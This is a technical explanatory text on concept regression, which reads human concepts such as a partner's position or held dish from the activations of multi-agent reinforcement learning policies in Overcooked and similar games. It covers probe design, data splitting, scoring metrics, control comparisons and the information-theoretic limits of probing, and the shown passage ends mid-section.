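# Reading human concepts from the activations of multi-agent policies

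## Multi-agent policies and the two ways of explaining them by concepts

Concept regression is a method for finding out what information a trained neural network contains. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its activations (the numbers its internal units produce), and fits a simple model that predicts a human concept from them. If the model predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the concept. Researchers have used this method to study AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. When agents learn to cooperate or compete, the interesting concepts are mostly about the other agents, such as where a teammate stands, what it is carrying, or which goal an opponent is heading for.

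### Two cooks in a kitchen

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action in an environment, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward over a whole run, or episode, as measured by the return, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to several agents in one environment.

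Much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid of floor tiles, counters, pots and dispensers. They have to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry the dish to the serving area. Each delivery earns both cooks a reward of 20. At every time step, each cook picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. For example, a cook who is holding an onion and facing an empty counter puts the onion down.

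The state is the complete description of the kitchen at one time step: where both cooks stand, which way they face, what they hold, how many onions are in each pot and how long the soup has been cooking. A cook's observation is the part of the state it receives as input. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems, this rule is a neural network called the policy network.

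The observation enters this network as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies them by weights, which are adjusted during training, adds up the results and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function, which gives a new list of numbers. The second layer does the same to that list, and so on until the last layer gives a probability for each action. The intermediate numbers are the activations. If $z^0$ is the observation and $f^l$ is the operation of layer $l$, the activations of that layer are $z^l = f^l(z^{l-1})$. The activations are different for every observation, and nobody assigns them a meaning. A unit in the second layer may give a high number whenever the other cook picks up a dish, or whenever some condition holds that people have no word for.

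### What a cook cannot see

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, point out that both cooks in the original kitchen observe everything, so neither has private information to pass on. Their new version limits each cook's view to a set radius. It also adds several ingredients, a recipe that varies between episodes, and a sign, visible only from nearby, that shows the current recipe. The cook at the pot may then have to work out the recipe from what its partner does. This is called partial observability, meaning that the state contains facts missing from the agent's observation.

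*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sets out the usual formal model for cooperative teams, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, each agent's possible actions and observations, the probabilities with which joint actions change the state, the probabilities of each observation, and a single reward for the whole team. The policy of agent $i$, written $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, gives the probability of action $a_i$ given the history $h_i$ of that agent's own observations and actions. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse, as Amato notes, but it may do perfectly well when the past adds nothing useful.

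Designers usually give a network recurrent memory instead of feeding it an ever longer list of past observations. In a recurrent layer, the activations at one time step are part of the layer's input at the next. These activations are called the "hidden state", a term unrelated to the parts of the kitchen's state that a cook can't see. Memory matters for concept regression. Suppose a cook saw its partner pick up a dish three steps ago and has since walked away, so the dish is no longer in its observation. If a probe, the simple model used in concept regression, can still predict from the cook's activations that the partner holds a dish, the information probably came through memory or from some clue still in view. In a fully observable kitchen, the same success would mean much less, because the dish is in the input.

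A limited view does not by itself force a network to track other agents. Gessler and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when neither the starting state nor the effects of actions are random, the best joint policy can be a fixed sequence of moves that depends only on the time step and each agent's identity. Two cooks could follow such a sequence to serve soup with no information about each other in their activations, which is one reason the new kitchen has random recipes.

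### How the cooks learn

The usual training method is self-play, in which agents learn together and never play with other partners. The resulting pairs do well together but often badly with unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in a kitchen with a long central counter. The agents averaged 163 points in self-play but 59 when paired with agents from the other runs. When the researchers began training episodes from a wider range of states, still without mixing the pairs, the average with unfamiliar partners rose to 140. In this kitchen, the agents therefore seem to have failed mainly because they faced situations they had not encountered in training, rather than because each pair had developed its own conventions. With either explanation, activations recorded with the usual partner cover only a narrow range of situations, so a probe that works on them may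 not work when the partner changes.

Agents in a team often have the same network weights, which is called parameter sharing. *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016) uses parameter sharing and gives each agent its own index number as an extra input, so that agents can behave differently. Each agent also keeps its own recurrent memory. "The activations of the second cook" then means the activations of the shared network when it processes the second cook's observation, memory and index.

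Training can also use more information than the agents will have later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralized training with decentralized execution as the dominant approach for cooperative teams. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. It may take the full state and every agent's actions as input, giving an estimate of the form $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The policy itself receives only its local observation, and the critic is discarded after training. When reading concepts from activations, it therefore matters which network they come from. Finding a teammate's position in the critic's activations is unsurprising if the critic had the whole kitchen as input, but finding it in the policy of a cook with a limited view would be a discovery.

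### Why the score does not show coordination

Carroll and colleagues used total reward as a proxy for the ability to coordinate, reasoning that a high score in their kitchens requires coordination. This is true for some floor plans, but where one cook can make and serve soup alone, two cooks who ignore each other can score the same as two who divide the work.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured this by counting "constructive interdependencies", which are in effect useful handovers. One cook's action has to create the condition for a later action by the other, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The onion must end up in a finished soup and not simply go back to the cook who gave it. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, they paired agents from two published training methods, COLE and HSP, with copies of themselves.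 Both pairs scored 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair 1.82.

Reward is a much better guide to cooperation in a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone. Across teams of one agent and one human, Biswas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between reward and handovers in that kitchen, compared with 0.19 in the one where cooperation was optional. Their count also misses some coordination, such as two cooks keeping out of each other's way in a narrow corridor, because it includes only cases where one cook's action enables another's.

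The same training method can produce pairs of agents that divide a task and pairs in which each agent does the whole task. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained cooks in a kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side. In one pair, one cook carried tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. In another, each cook worked through the whole recipe on its own side. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, found similar variation when they trained three agents 50 times in a simple landscape where climbing any of three hills earned a reward. They show two runs with similar final returns in which the agents had settled on different hills.

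Watching replays helps a lot in understanding a pair of cooks, but the same movements may have more than one explanation. Two cooks who never collide may each be responding to the other's position, or they may have learned routes that happen not to cross. Pairing one of them with a new partner would show which explanation is right. To find out before then, a researcher has to examine what information the policy network carries.

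### Concepts and labelling functions

A concept, in this line of work, is a quantity or category that people understand and that a program can compute for each situation. The program that computes it is the labelling function. For the concept "my partner holds a dish" it is

$$c(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the partner holds a dish in state } s, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Grupen's concepts for the cooking game show the usual range. Some are yes-or-no, such as whether a cook has a tomato, a dish or a soup. The number of tomatoes in the pot is a category. Others are quantities: each cook's position and orientation, the position of the pot, how far the soup has cooked, and where the loose tomatoes and dishes are.

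The labelling function takes the state $s$ as input, whereas the cook has only its observation. In Grupen's kitchen, each cook receives its own position and orientation and an image of the five-by-five block of tiles around it. The simulator stores the exact contents of every tile, so a researcher can label "my partner holds a dish" correctly even at time steps when the partner is out of view. The researcher can then check whether a cook's network carries information about things beyond its current observation.

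Some interesting concepts have no ready-made labelling function. A researcher can't tell from a single state whether "my partner is about to fetch a dish" is true, but can label it afterwards from what the partner did over the next few steps of the recording. "My partner is being helpful" can't be labelled until someone writes a rule for it, and every result is then about helpfulness as that rule defines it. The researcher always chooses the list of concepts, and the policy may depend on things the researcher didn't think to include.

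### Reading concepts out or building them in

Researchers can connect concepts to a policy after it is trained or build them into its design, a contrast that Grupen's dissertation sets out in full. Post-hoc methods, in his terms, try to extract an explanation from a trained network. In concept regression, for example, the researcher leaves the policy as it is and regresses the concept from its activations. Intrinsically interpretable methods change the design before training starts. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a workshop paper by Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), proposes concept bottleneck policies, which first predict the concepts and then choose an action from those predictions alone. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents a similar approach for teams of robots, in which a human expert supplies the concepts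 and can correct a wrong prediction while the robots are running.

Under concept regression, the cook learns to make soup in whatever way earns reward. The researcher then checks whether "my partner holds a dish" can be predicted from the cook's activations, and it may well not be. A cook with a built-in concept layer has to estimate "my partner holds a dish" at every step, because the training penalizes wrong estimates. The concept is therefore in the network by design, but the researcher still has to find out how accurate the estimates are and how much the cook's actions depend on them.

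Building concepts into the policy requires labels throughout training and a list of concepts chosen before anyone has seen how the agents will behave. Grupen mentions that this often reduces performance, and warns that a concept bottleneck works well only with a sufficiently rich set of concepts, which can be hard to put together by hand in a complicated environment. Regression can be done after the agents are trained, so a researcher can test new concepts on the same network. However, it does not establish that the concept affects the cook's decisions.

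The word "post-hoc" can mislead here because it has two senses. Grupen and colleagues describe their method as enabling "post-hoc behavioral analysis", because they overwrite a trained bottleneck policy's concept estimates and observe the effect on the team. This analysis happens after training, but it relies on concept estimates that were designed into the policy. In the stricter sense, a post-hoc method explains a model that was not designed to be explained.

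Concept regression is one of several post-hoc methods for explaining multi-agent systems. Behaviour clustering groups recorded episodes by similar conduct. The method of Omidshafiei and colleagues does this for the whole team and for each agent at once, without access to the policies. Action-sequence explanation condenses long recordings into a short account of which agents do what and when. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out the condensed sequences as a strategy and got a win rate of 93.2%, against 93.7% for the original policy. Attribution estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's result, for instance with Shapley values from game theory. Because clustering and action sequences need only a record of behaviour, they are easy to apply to almost any system, but they cannot distinguish a cook that responds to its partner's position from one that has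 learned a convenient route if the two move alike in the recordings.

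## How a concept is regressed from activations, step by step

The technique came from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer in networks that classify images. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, because a probe measures the network without changing it.

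A probe measures how easily a fact can be extracted from a layer's activations, and for a linear probe "easily" means with a single weighted sum. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but can't add any. Later layers are still worth probing because they can make the remaining information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw computer code for the same scene. The code contains more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

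### Choosing the concept

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) define a concept as any function that turns the network's input into a number. They took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has a pinned piece. In a kitchen environment where the agent sees only part of the kitchen, the labels come from the full state rather than the network's input.

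The researcher also has to choose the moment a concept describes. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one agent at each. Their concept was the landmark where a given agent would end the episode, so they could label the earlier time steps only once the episode was over. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), a study of agents that play capture the flag, applied 40 yes-or-no questions about the game to the distant past, the recent past, the present and the future, producing 200 concepts.

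Labels for intentions take more care. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), one concept for the cooking game is the intention to pick up an onion from the onion pile, and the environment provides a yes-or-no label. A rule for labeling this intention from recordings needs a time limit. A cook that picks up an onion twelve steps later, after fetching a dish, may or may not have intended to do so at the start, but the rule must still assign a yes or a no.

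### Recording play

The researcher now stops all training and lets the agents play. Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 time steps each and saved every agent's observations, activations and actions.

Regressing a concept about the partner can require recordings with different partners. If every recording has the same partner, a label such as "my partner is slow" never changes, so it can't be regressed. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether a cook's memory contains information about how fast its partner works. They paired the cook with 46 partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and recorded 20 episodes with each partner in each of five kitchens.

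Agents that train together can cause a milder form of the same problem. In one of Matiisen and colleagues' training runs, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore trained new agents and shuffled their order in each episode, which removed the fixed preferences. This made the probe scores meaningful, but they describe only the agents trained with shuffling.

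A researcher who wants to compare checkpoints, which are versions of a network from different points in training, must also decide which situations to run them on. If each checkpoint plays its own games, the situations change along with the network, and either change could raise the score. McGrath and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same positions from human games, so any change in the score had to come from the network. For a policy with memory, the researcher would have to feed in each recorded episode from its first observation, because the activations at step 40 depend on the previous 39 steps. The drawback of a fixed set is that it may contain situations the agent would seldom reach in its own games.

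### Storing the activations

The result is a large table in which each row holds the activations $z_n$ of one layer of one agent's network at one time step, the concept's value $c_n$, and the episode, agent and checkpoint. A row holds 16,384 activations if it comes from one of AlphaZero's 20 main layers, but only 128 if it comes from the memory of Mon-Williams and colleagues' cook.

Storing activations from several layers and checkpoints is more useful than storing only the last layer of the final checkpoint. McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe for every concept at every layer and at many checkpoints, and plotted the scores as a surface over depth and training time. Some concepts were easiest to decode from an early layer and much harder to decode from later ones. Longer training can also make a concept harder to decode. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical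 reinforcement learning* (2025) probed a six-layer network, trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour, for the subgoal being pursued. The probes did worse on checkpoints trained beyond 100,000 steps.

With several agents, each probe uses the activations of one agent, the observer, to predict an attribute of a target agent. Three agents make nine observer-target pairs, counting each agent paired with itself, and Matiisen and colleagues fitted probes for all nine. The self-pairs are useful for comparison because an agent's activations determine where it goes, so they should predict its destination better than they predict another agent's.

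The researcher also has to choose whether to read activations from the policy network, often called the actor, or from the critic. The players in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) have a separate recurrent memory for each, so it is clear which one a concept was read from. In AlphaZero, the same 20 layers feed both the choice of move and the estimate of who will win, so a concept found in those layers might be used for either output or both.

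Whether one probe can serve all the agents depends on how they were trained. Alain and Bengio note that the neurons in two separately trained copies of a network may have entirely different roles. Unit 17 in one agent may then be unrelated to unit 17 in another, so each agent needs its own probe. Agents that share weights can share a probe, which can then be trained on data from all of them. But if the network also receives each agent's index number, it may encode the same concept differently for each agent, so it's sensible to score a shared probe on each one separately.

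One can also fit a separate probe for each time step, as Matiisen and colleagues did for all 25 steps. This shows how early in an episode the destination becomes decodable, but not whether the network encodes it in the same way throughout. To test that, one would fit a probe at step 5 and score it at step 20.

### Splitting the data by episode

The researcher fits the probe on one part of the table and scores it on another. If the researcher splits the rows at random, the score will be too high. For example, if a teammate is six tiles away at step 40, it is still about six tiles away at step 41, and the activations have hardly changed. A probe trained on step 40 can do well on step 41 by memorising a near-copy. The problem is worse for anything that stays fixed during an episode, such as the recipe or the partner's speed, because a probe that can recognise the episode can reuse the value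 from its training rows.

The remedy is to put each episode entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Matiisen and colleagues held out a quarter of their episodes for testing. The capture-the-flag study used three-fold cross-validation, which split the episodes into three groups and used each group once as the test set. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions but sampled individual positions rather than whole games. This probably did little harm, since they drew about 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, or roughly one per game.

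Splitting by episode is not enough to show that a probe works on new partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their probes on 16 of the 20 episodes with each partner and tested them on the other 4, so every partner in the test set was also in the training set. Holding out every episode with certain partners would be a harder test, and it is the right one if the claim is that the probe detects slow partners in general rather than recognizing particular partners from training.

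Most studies also need a third group of episodes, the validation set, for choosing settings such as the strength of the penalty described below. Choosing these settings on the test set would inflate the final score.

### Fitting the probe

For a quantity such as distance, the usual probe is a linear regression,

$$\hat c_n = w^\top z_n + b,$$

where $\hat c_n$ is the predicted value, $w$ has one weight for each unit in the layer, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means finding the weights that make the squared errors small. With 16,384 weights, however, a probe can also fit accidents of the training data, so the researcher adds a penalty on large weights. The L1 penalty, also called the lasso, gives

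$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(c_n - w^\top z_n - b\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_k |w_k|,$$

and the L2 penalty, or ridge regression, gives

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(c_n - w^\top z_n - b\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_k w_k^2.$$

$N$ is the number of training rows, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The L1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the fitted probe uses only some of the units and the researcher can see which. The L2 penalty shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. When two units carry nearly the same information, L1 tends to keep one, somewhat arbitrarily, and L2 divides the weight between them. Both penalties depend on the scale of the activations, so researchers commonly rescale every unit to the same variance before fitting the probe.

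McGrath and colleagues used an L1 penalty and describe how it can hide a concept. For example, a network might have one unit for each square of the chessboard, active when the opponent's queen is on that square and can be captured. Together, these units contain complete information about whether the queen can be captured. But a sparse probe may keep only the units for squares where this happens often, so it won't get a perfect score.

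For a yes-or-no concept, such as "my partner holds a dish", the standard probe is logistic regression. It puts the weighted sum through a function that gives a probability,

$$\hat p_n = \sigma(w^\top z_n + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

and the usual fit minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[c_n \log \hat p_n + (1-c_n)\log(1-\hat p_n)\Big]$$

plus either penalty. This loss is large when the probe gives a low probability to what turned out to be true. With more than two categories, such as three landmarks, the probe computes a weighted sum for each category and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A difference between two layers is then unlikely to be an accident of the fitting.

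### The weights as a direction

The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses such a direction to represent a concept. The user collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

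Kim and colleagues then measured how the network's output changes when the activations move slightly along the concept vector $v$. If $h_k$ is the output for class $k$ as a function of the activations, the sensitivity for one input is $\nabla h_k \cdot v$. Their summary score is the share of inputs in class $k$ for which this sensitivity is positive. For a cook's policy, $h_k$ could be the score of the action "interact" and $v$ the direction for "my partner holds a dish". Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fit with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

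Later work found problems with treating the classifier's weights as the concept's direction. A classifier only has to separate the two sets, so it may put weight on a unit just because doing so cancels noise in another. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that vectors from a support vector machine, the common method, can give arbitrary sensitivity scores even where the true answer is known. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that the vectors for two concepts can be entangled, and that a vector can depend on where in the image the concept appears. Position matters at least as much in multi-agent settings such as a kitchen or a football pitch. These problems don't affect how well a probe predicts, but they make its weights a poor guide to how the network represents the concept.

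### Linear or nonlinear probes

A probe can also be a small neural network or a set of decision trees, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) show in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* that a linear probe may miss information that is present in the activations. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the position from them, which it did almost perfectly. Anything in the rebuilt position must therefore have been in the 32 numbers. As training went on, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt positions showed that the information was still there. A probe with two hidden layers followed the true trend much more closely.

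A flexible probe may compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the policy's activations. A large enough network trained on the raw contents of a fully visible kitchen will learn to compute the distance between the cooks, whatever the policy does with that information. McGrath and colleagues used only linear probes for this reason. Nonlinear probes also need more data, so Pálsson and Björnsson used a million positions to ensure that all their probe types had enough.

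It is reasonable to fit both a linear and a nonlinear probe and compare how well they predict the concept. The football study did this for four concepts, including whether a teammate was the player closest to the ball, and found no significant advantage for a nonlinear probe, so the linear probe had missed little. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the activations contain the information, but it is unclear how much of the concept the probe computed itself. Fitting the same nonlinear probe to the raw observations would help determine this.

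### Scoring the probe

For quantities, the usual score is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2},$$

computed on the held-out rows, where $\bar c$ is the mean of the true values. The numerator is the residual sum of squares, which is the probe's total squared error. The denominator, the total sum of squares, is the error one would make by always guessing the mean. A perfect probe scores 1 and a constant guess at the mean scores 0. On held-out data the score can also be negative, when a probe does worse than that guess. *SkyNet* (2026), a study of card-playing agents, probed three internal representations for the sums of both players' hidden cards. Only one of them scored above zero for both players, with 0.076 for the agent's own cards and 0.168 for the opponent's.

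For yes-or-no concepts, accuracy is an adequate measure when the two answers are about equally common, but it is misleading otherwise. Suppose a partner holds a dish in 50 of 1,000 held-out time steps. A probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. Another probe correctly answers "yes" in 40 of those 50 steps and wrongly answers "yes" in 95 of the other 950. It is only 89.5% accurate, although it is the better probe because it usually detects when the partner is holding a dish.

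Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the probe's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases. The constant probe gets 50%, and the other probe gets 85%, the average of 80% and 90%. McGrath and colleagues corrected for it by using data that were half "yes" and half "no". They then rescaled accuracy $a$ to $2a - 1$, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, as with $R^2$.

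Both kinds of accuracy depend on the probability at which the probe's answer switches from "no" to "yes". The capture-the-flag study used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing that threshold. This area equals the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly picked "yes" case than to a randomly picked "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It suits comparisons across many concepts, some common and some rare.

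For rare events, neither balanced accuracy nor the area under the curve shows how often a "yes" is wrong. In the dish example, 95 of the 135 "yes" answers are false alarms. The F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of real cases found, is a better measure if someone intends to act on a probe's alarms. Here it is only 0.43. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) used F1 to score predictions of which objectives each team would take in the video game Dota 2.

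### Running the control comparisons

A probe's score means little without a control, which is the same regression run on inputs that should do worse, for reasons the next section explains. One control fits the probe to the raw observation instead of the activations. A single observation may be an unfair comparison for an agent with memory, because it may not show, for instance, how fast the ball is moving. The football study therefore gave its control five consecutive observations, which are enough to infer velocity but leave out anything the player saw ten steps ago.

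Another control probes the same network with its random starting weights, because random layers can make a probe more accurate. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network meant to classify handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The control isn't always informative, though. In Pálsson and Björnsson's chess engine, subtracting the untrained network's score did little to show which concepts mattered for playing strength.

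A third control breaks the link between activations and labels. McGrath and colleagues replaced the concept with random numbers, and Mon-Williams and colleagues kept the true labels but replaced the activations. One can also shuffle the labels. If the label is constant within an episode, the shuffle should swap labels between whole episodes, because shuffling single time steps would remove the constancy that a probe can exploit to score well without detecting the concept.

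A made-up example shows how to read the results. Three linear probes, each fitted to a different input, predict the same concept, the distance to a teammate, on a test set of four time steps from held-out episodes.

| | Step A | Step B | Step C | Step D | Squared error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | | |
| Probe on activations | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0.90 |
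| Probe on raw observations | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 4 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 0.55 |

The mean distance is 5, so the total sum of squares is $9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20$. The probe on activations is off by one at the first and last steps, and its score is $1 - 2/20 = 0.90$.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.60 suggests that the trained network has made the distance easier to read than it was in the observation. This doesn't require new information if the observation lists the teammate's horizontal and vertical offsets, since they determine the distance exactly. But distance is not a weighted sum of the offsets, so a linear probe can only approximate it from them. The probe on raw observations does no better than sorting the steps into near and far. If the teammate was sometimes out of view, the network's memory could also explain the gap. A control probe on several past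 observations would help separate the two explanations.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.55 suggests that the improvement came from training, not just from passing the observation through several layers. If the untrained network had scored 0.88, the architecture alone would have explained almost the whole result. The difference between 0.60 and 0.55 is a single unit of squared error, which is too small to interpret and is not evidence that the random layers made the distance easier to read.

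The choice of formula also matters. Some researchers report the squared correlation between predictions and true values, which would be 0.98, 0.80 and 0.77 for these three probes. This measure doesn't penalize predictions for being consistently too high or too spread out, so it inflates the untrained network's score in particular. Four time steps are also far too few for a real study. If the probe on activations had predicted 6 instead of 7 at the last step, its $R^2$ would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.75, a drop equal to half its lead over the raw observations. A real study needs many held-out episodes and, preferably, several separately trained sets of agents, to show how much each gap varies from one to the next.

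## What a high decoding score can and cannot establish

In the made-up example above, the probe on the activations scored higher than the probe on the raw observations. If the network's only input is the current observation, the higher score cannot come from information about the teammate that the observations lack.

### A layer cannot add information

The mutual information between a concept $C$ and an observation $O$ is $I(C;O) = H(C) - H(C \mid O)$. Here $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the concept, in bits, and $H(C \mid O)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the observation. Let $Z$ be the activations of a layer. The information that $O$ and $Z$ carry together can be split up in two ways:

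$$I(C;O,Z) = I(C;O) + I(C;Z \mid O) = I(C;Z) + I(C;O \mid Z).$$

The network computes its activations $Z$ from the observation $O$, so $Z$ adds no information about a concept $C$ once $O$ is known, and $I(C;Z \mid O) = 0$. The chain rule then gives $I(C;O) = I(C;Z) + I(C;O \mid Z)$. Since $I(C;O \mid Z)$ can't be negative, $I(C;Z) \le I(C;O)$, which is the data-processing inequality. It holds even for concepts labelled from the full state, because the state affects the activations only through the observation.

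The bound is looser for a policy with memory, because the policy's activations depend on every observation since the start of the episode. It becomes $I(C;h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the agent's whole history up to step $t$. A control probe that receives only the last few observations may not reach this bound.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this inequality to suggest that probing for grammatical properties might not be well-founded. They studied BERT, a language model that almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences. In principle, one can therefore recover the sentence from the activations, so the two contain exactly the same information about grammar. By the same argument, any layer in a cook's policy that keeps different observations distinct, trained or untrained, has all the information in the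 observation about every concept.

### Usable information

Total information ignores how hard it is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

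$$H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[z](c)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to C) = H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid Z).$$

The term $f[z](c)$ is the probability, or probability density, that predictor $f$ assigns to the true value $c$ after receiving $z$, and $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the concept. A linear probe's score therefore measures usable information. Computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

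Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept that activations cannot contain more information about a concept than the input does, but conclude that probes were never meant to estimate mutual information. If a probe scores higher on the activations than on the input, the network has made the concept easier to read, which largely answers the worry about probing.

### Two bits and a random unit

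Such a gain can be large. For example, let $a$ be 1 when a cook holds a dish and $b$ be 1 when its partner does, with all four combinations equally likely. The concept $c$ is "exactly one of us holds a dish".

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $u = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$ | $a + b - 2u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average of $c$ is ½ whether $a$ is 0 or 1, and likewise for $b$. The best linear regression on $a$ and $b$ therefore gives both a weight of zero and always predicts ½. Its squared error over the four cases is 1, equal to the total sum of squares, so $R^2 = 0$. If the probe also receives the unit $u$, it can compute $c = a + b - 2u$ exactly, and $R^2 = 1$. The mutual information is one bit in both cases, but the linear usable information rises from 0 to ¼, the variance of $c$.

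The network doesn't have to learn this unit. Suppose random weights give the unit $v = \max(0,\ 0.7a + 0.4b - 0.5)$. Its values in the four rows are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and $c = 2a + b - 5v$ is again exact. Almost any unit of this type works if it is active in some of the four rows and zero in others, so an untrained layer with a hundred units is very likely to contain one. A jump in the decoding score from 0 to 1 may show only that a nonlinear layer lies between the observation and the probe.

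This is why a study needs the untrained-network control, which sometimes shows that training added almost nothing to the decoding score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a policy network trained to build molecules. An untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. Training clearly had an effect, since only the trained policy could produce good molecules, but these probes couldn't detect it.

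How much structure a random network's activations have also depends on its input. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) compared two policies for picking up an object. The policy that received a compressed code of the scene showed similar structure in its activations before and after training, while the one that received full images showed no such structure before training. The kitchen's list of positions and objects probably behaves more like the compressed code, so the random-network control would matter a good deal there.

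### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels follow no rule, a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

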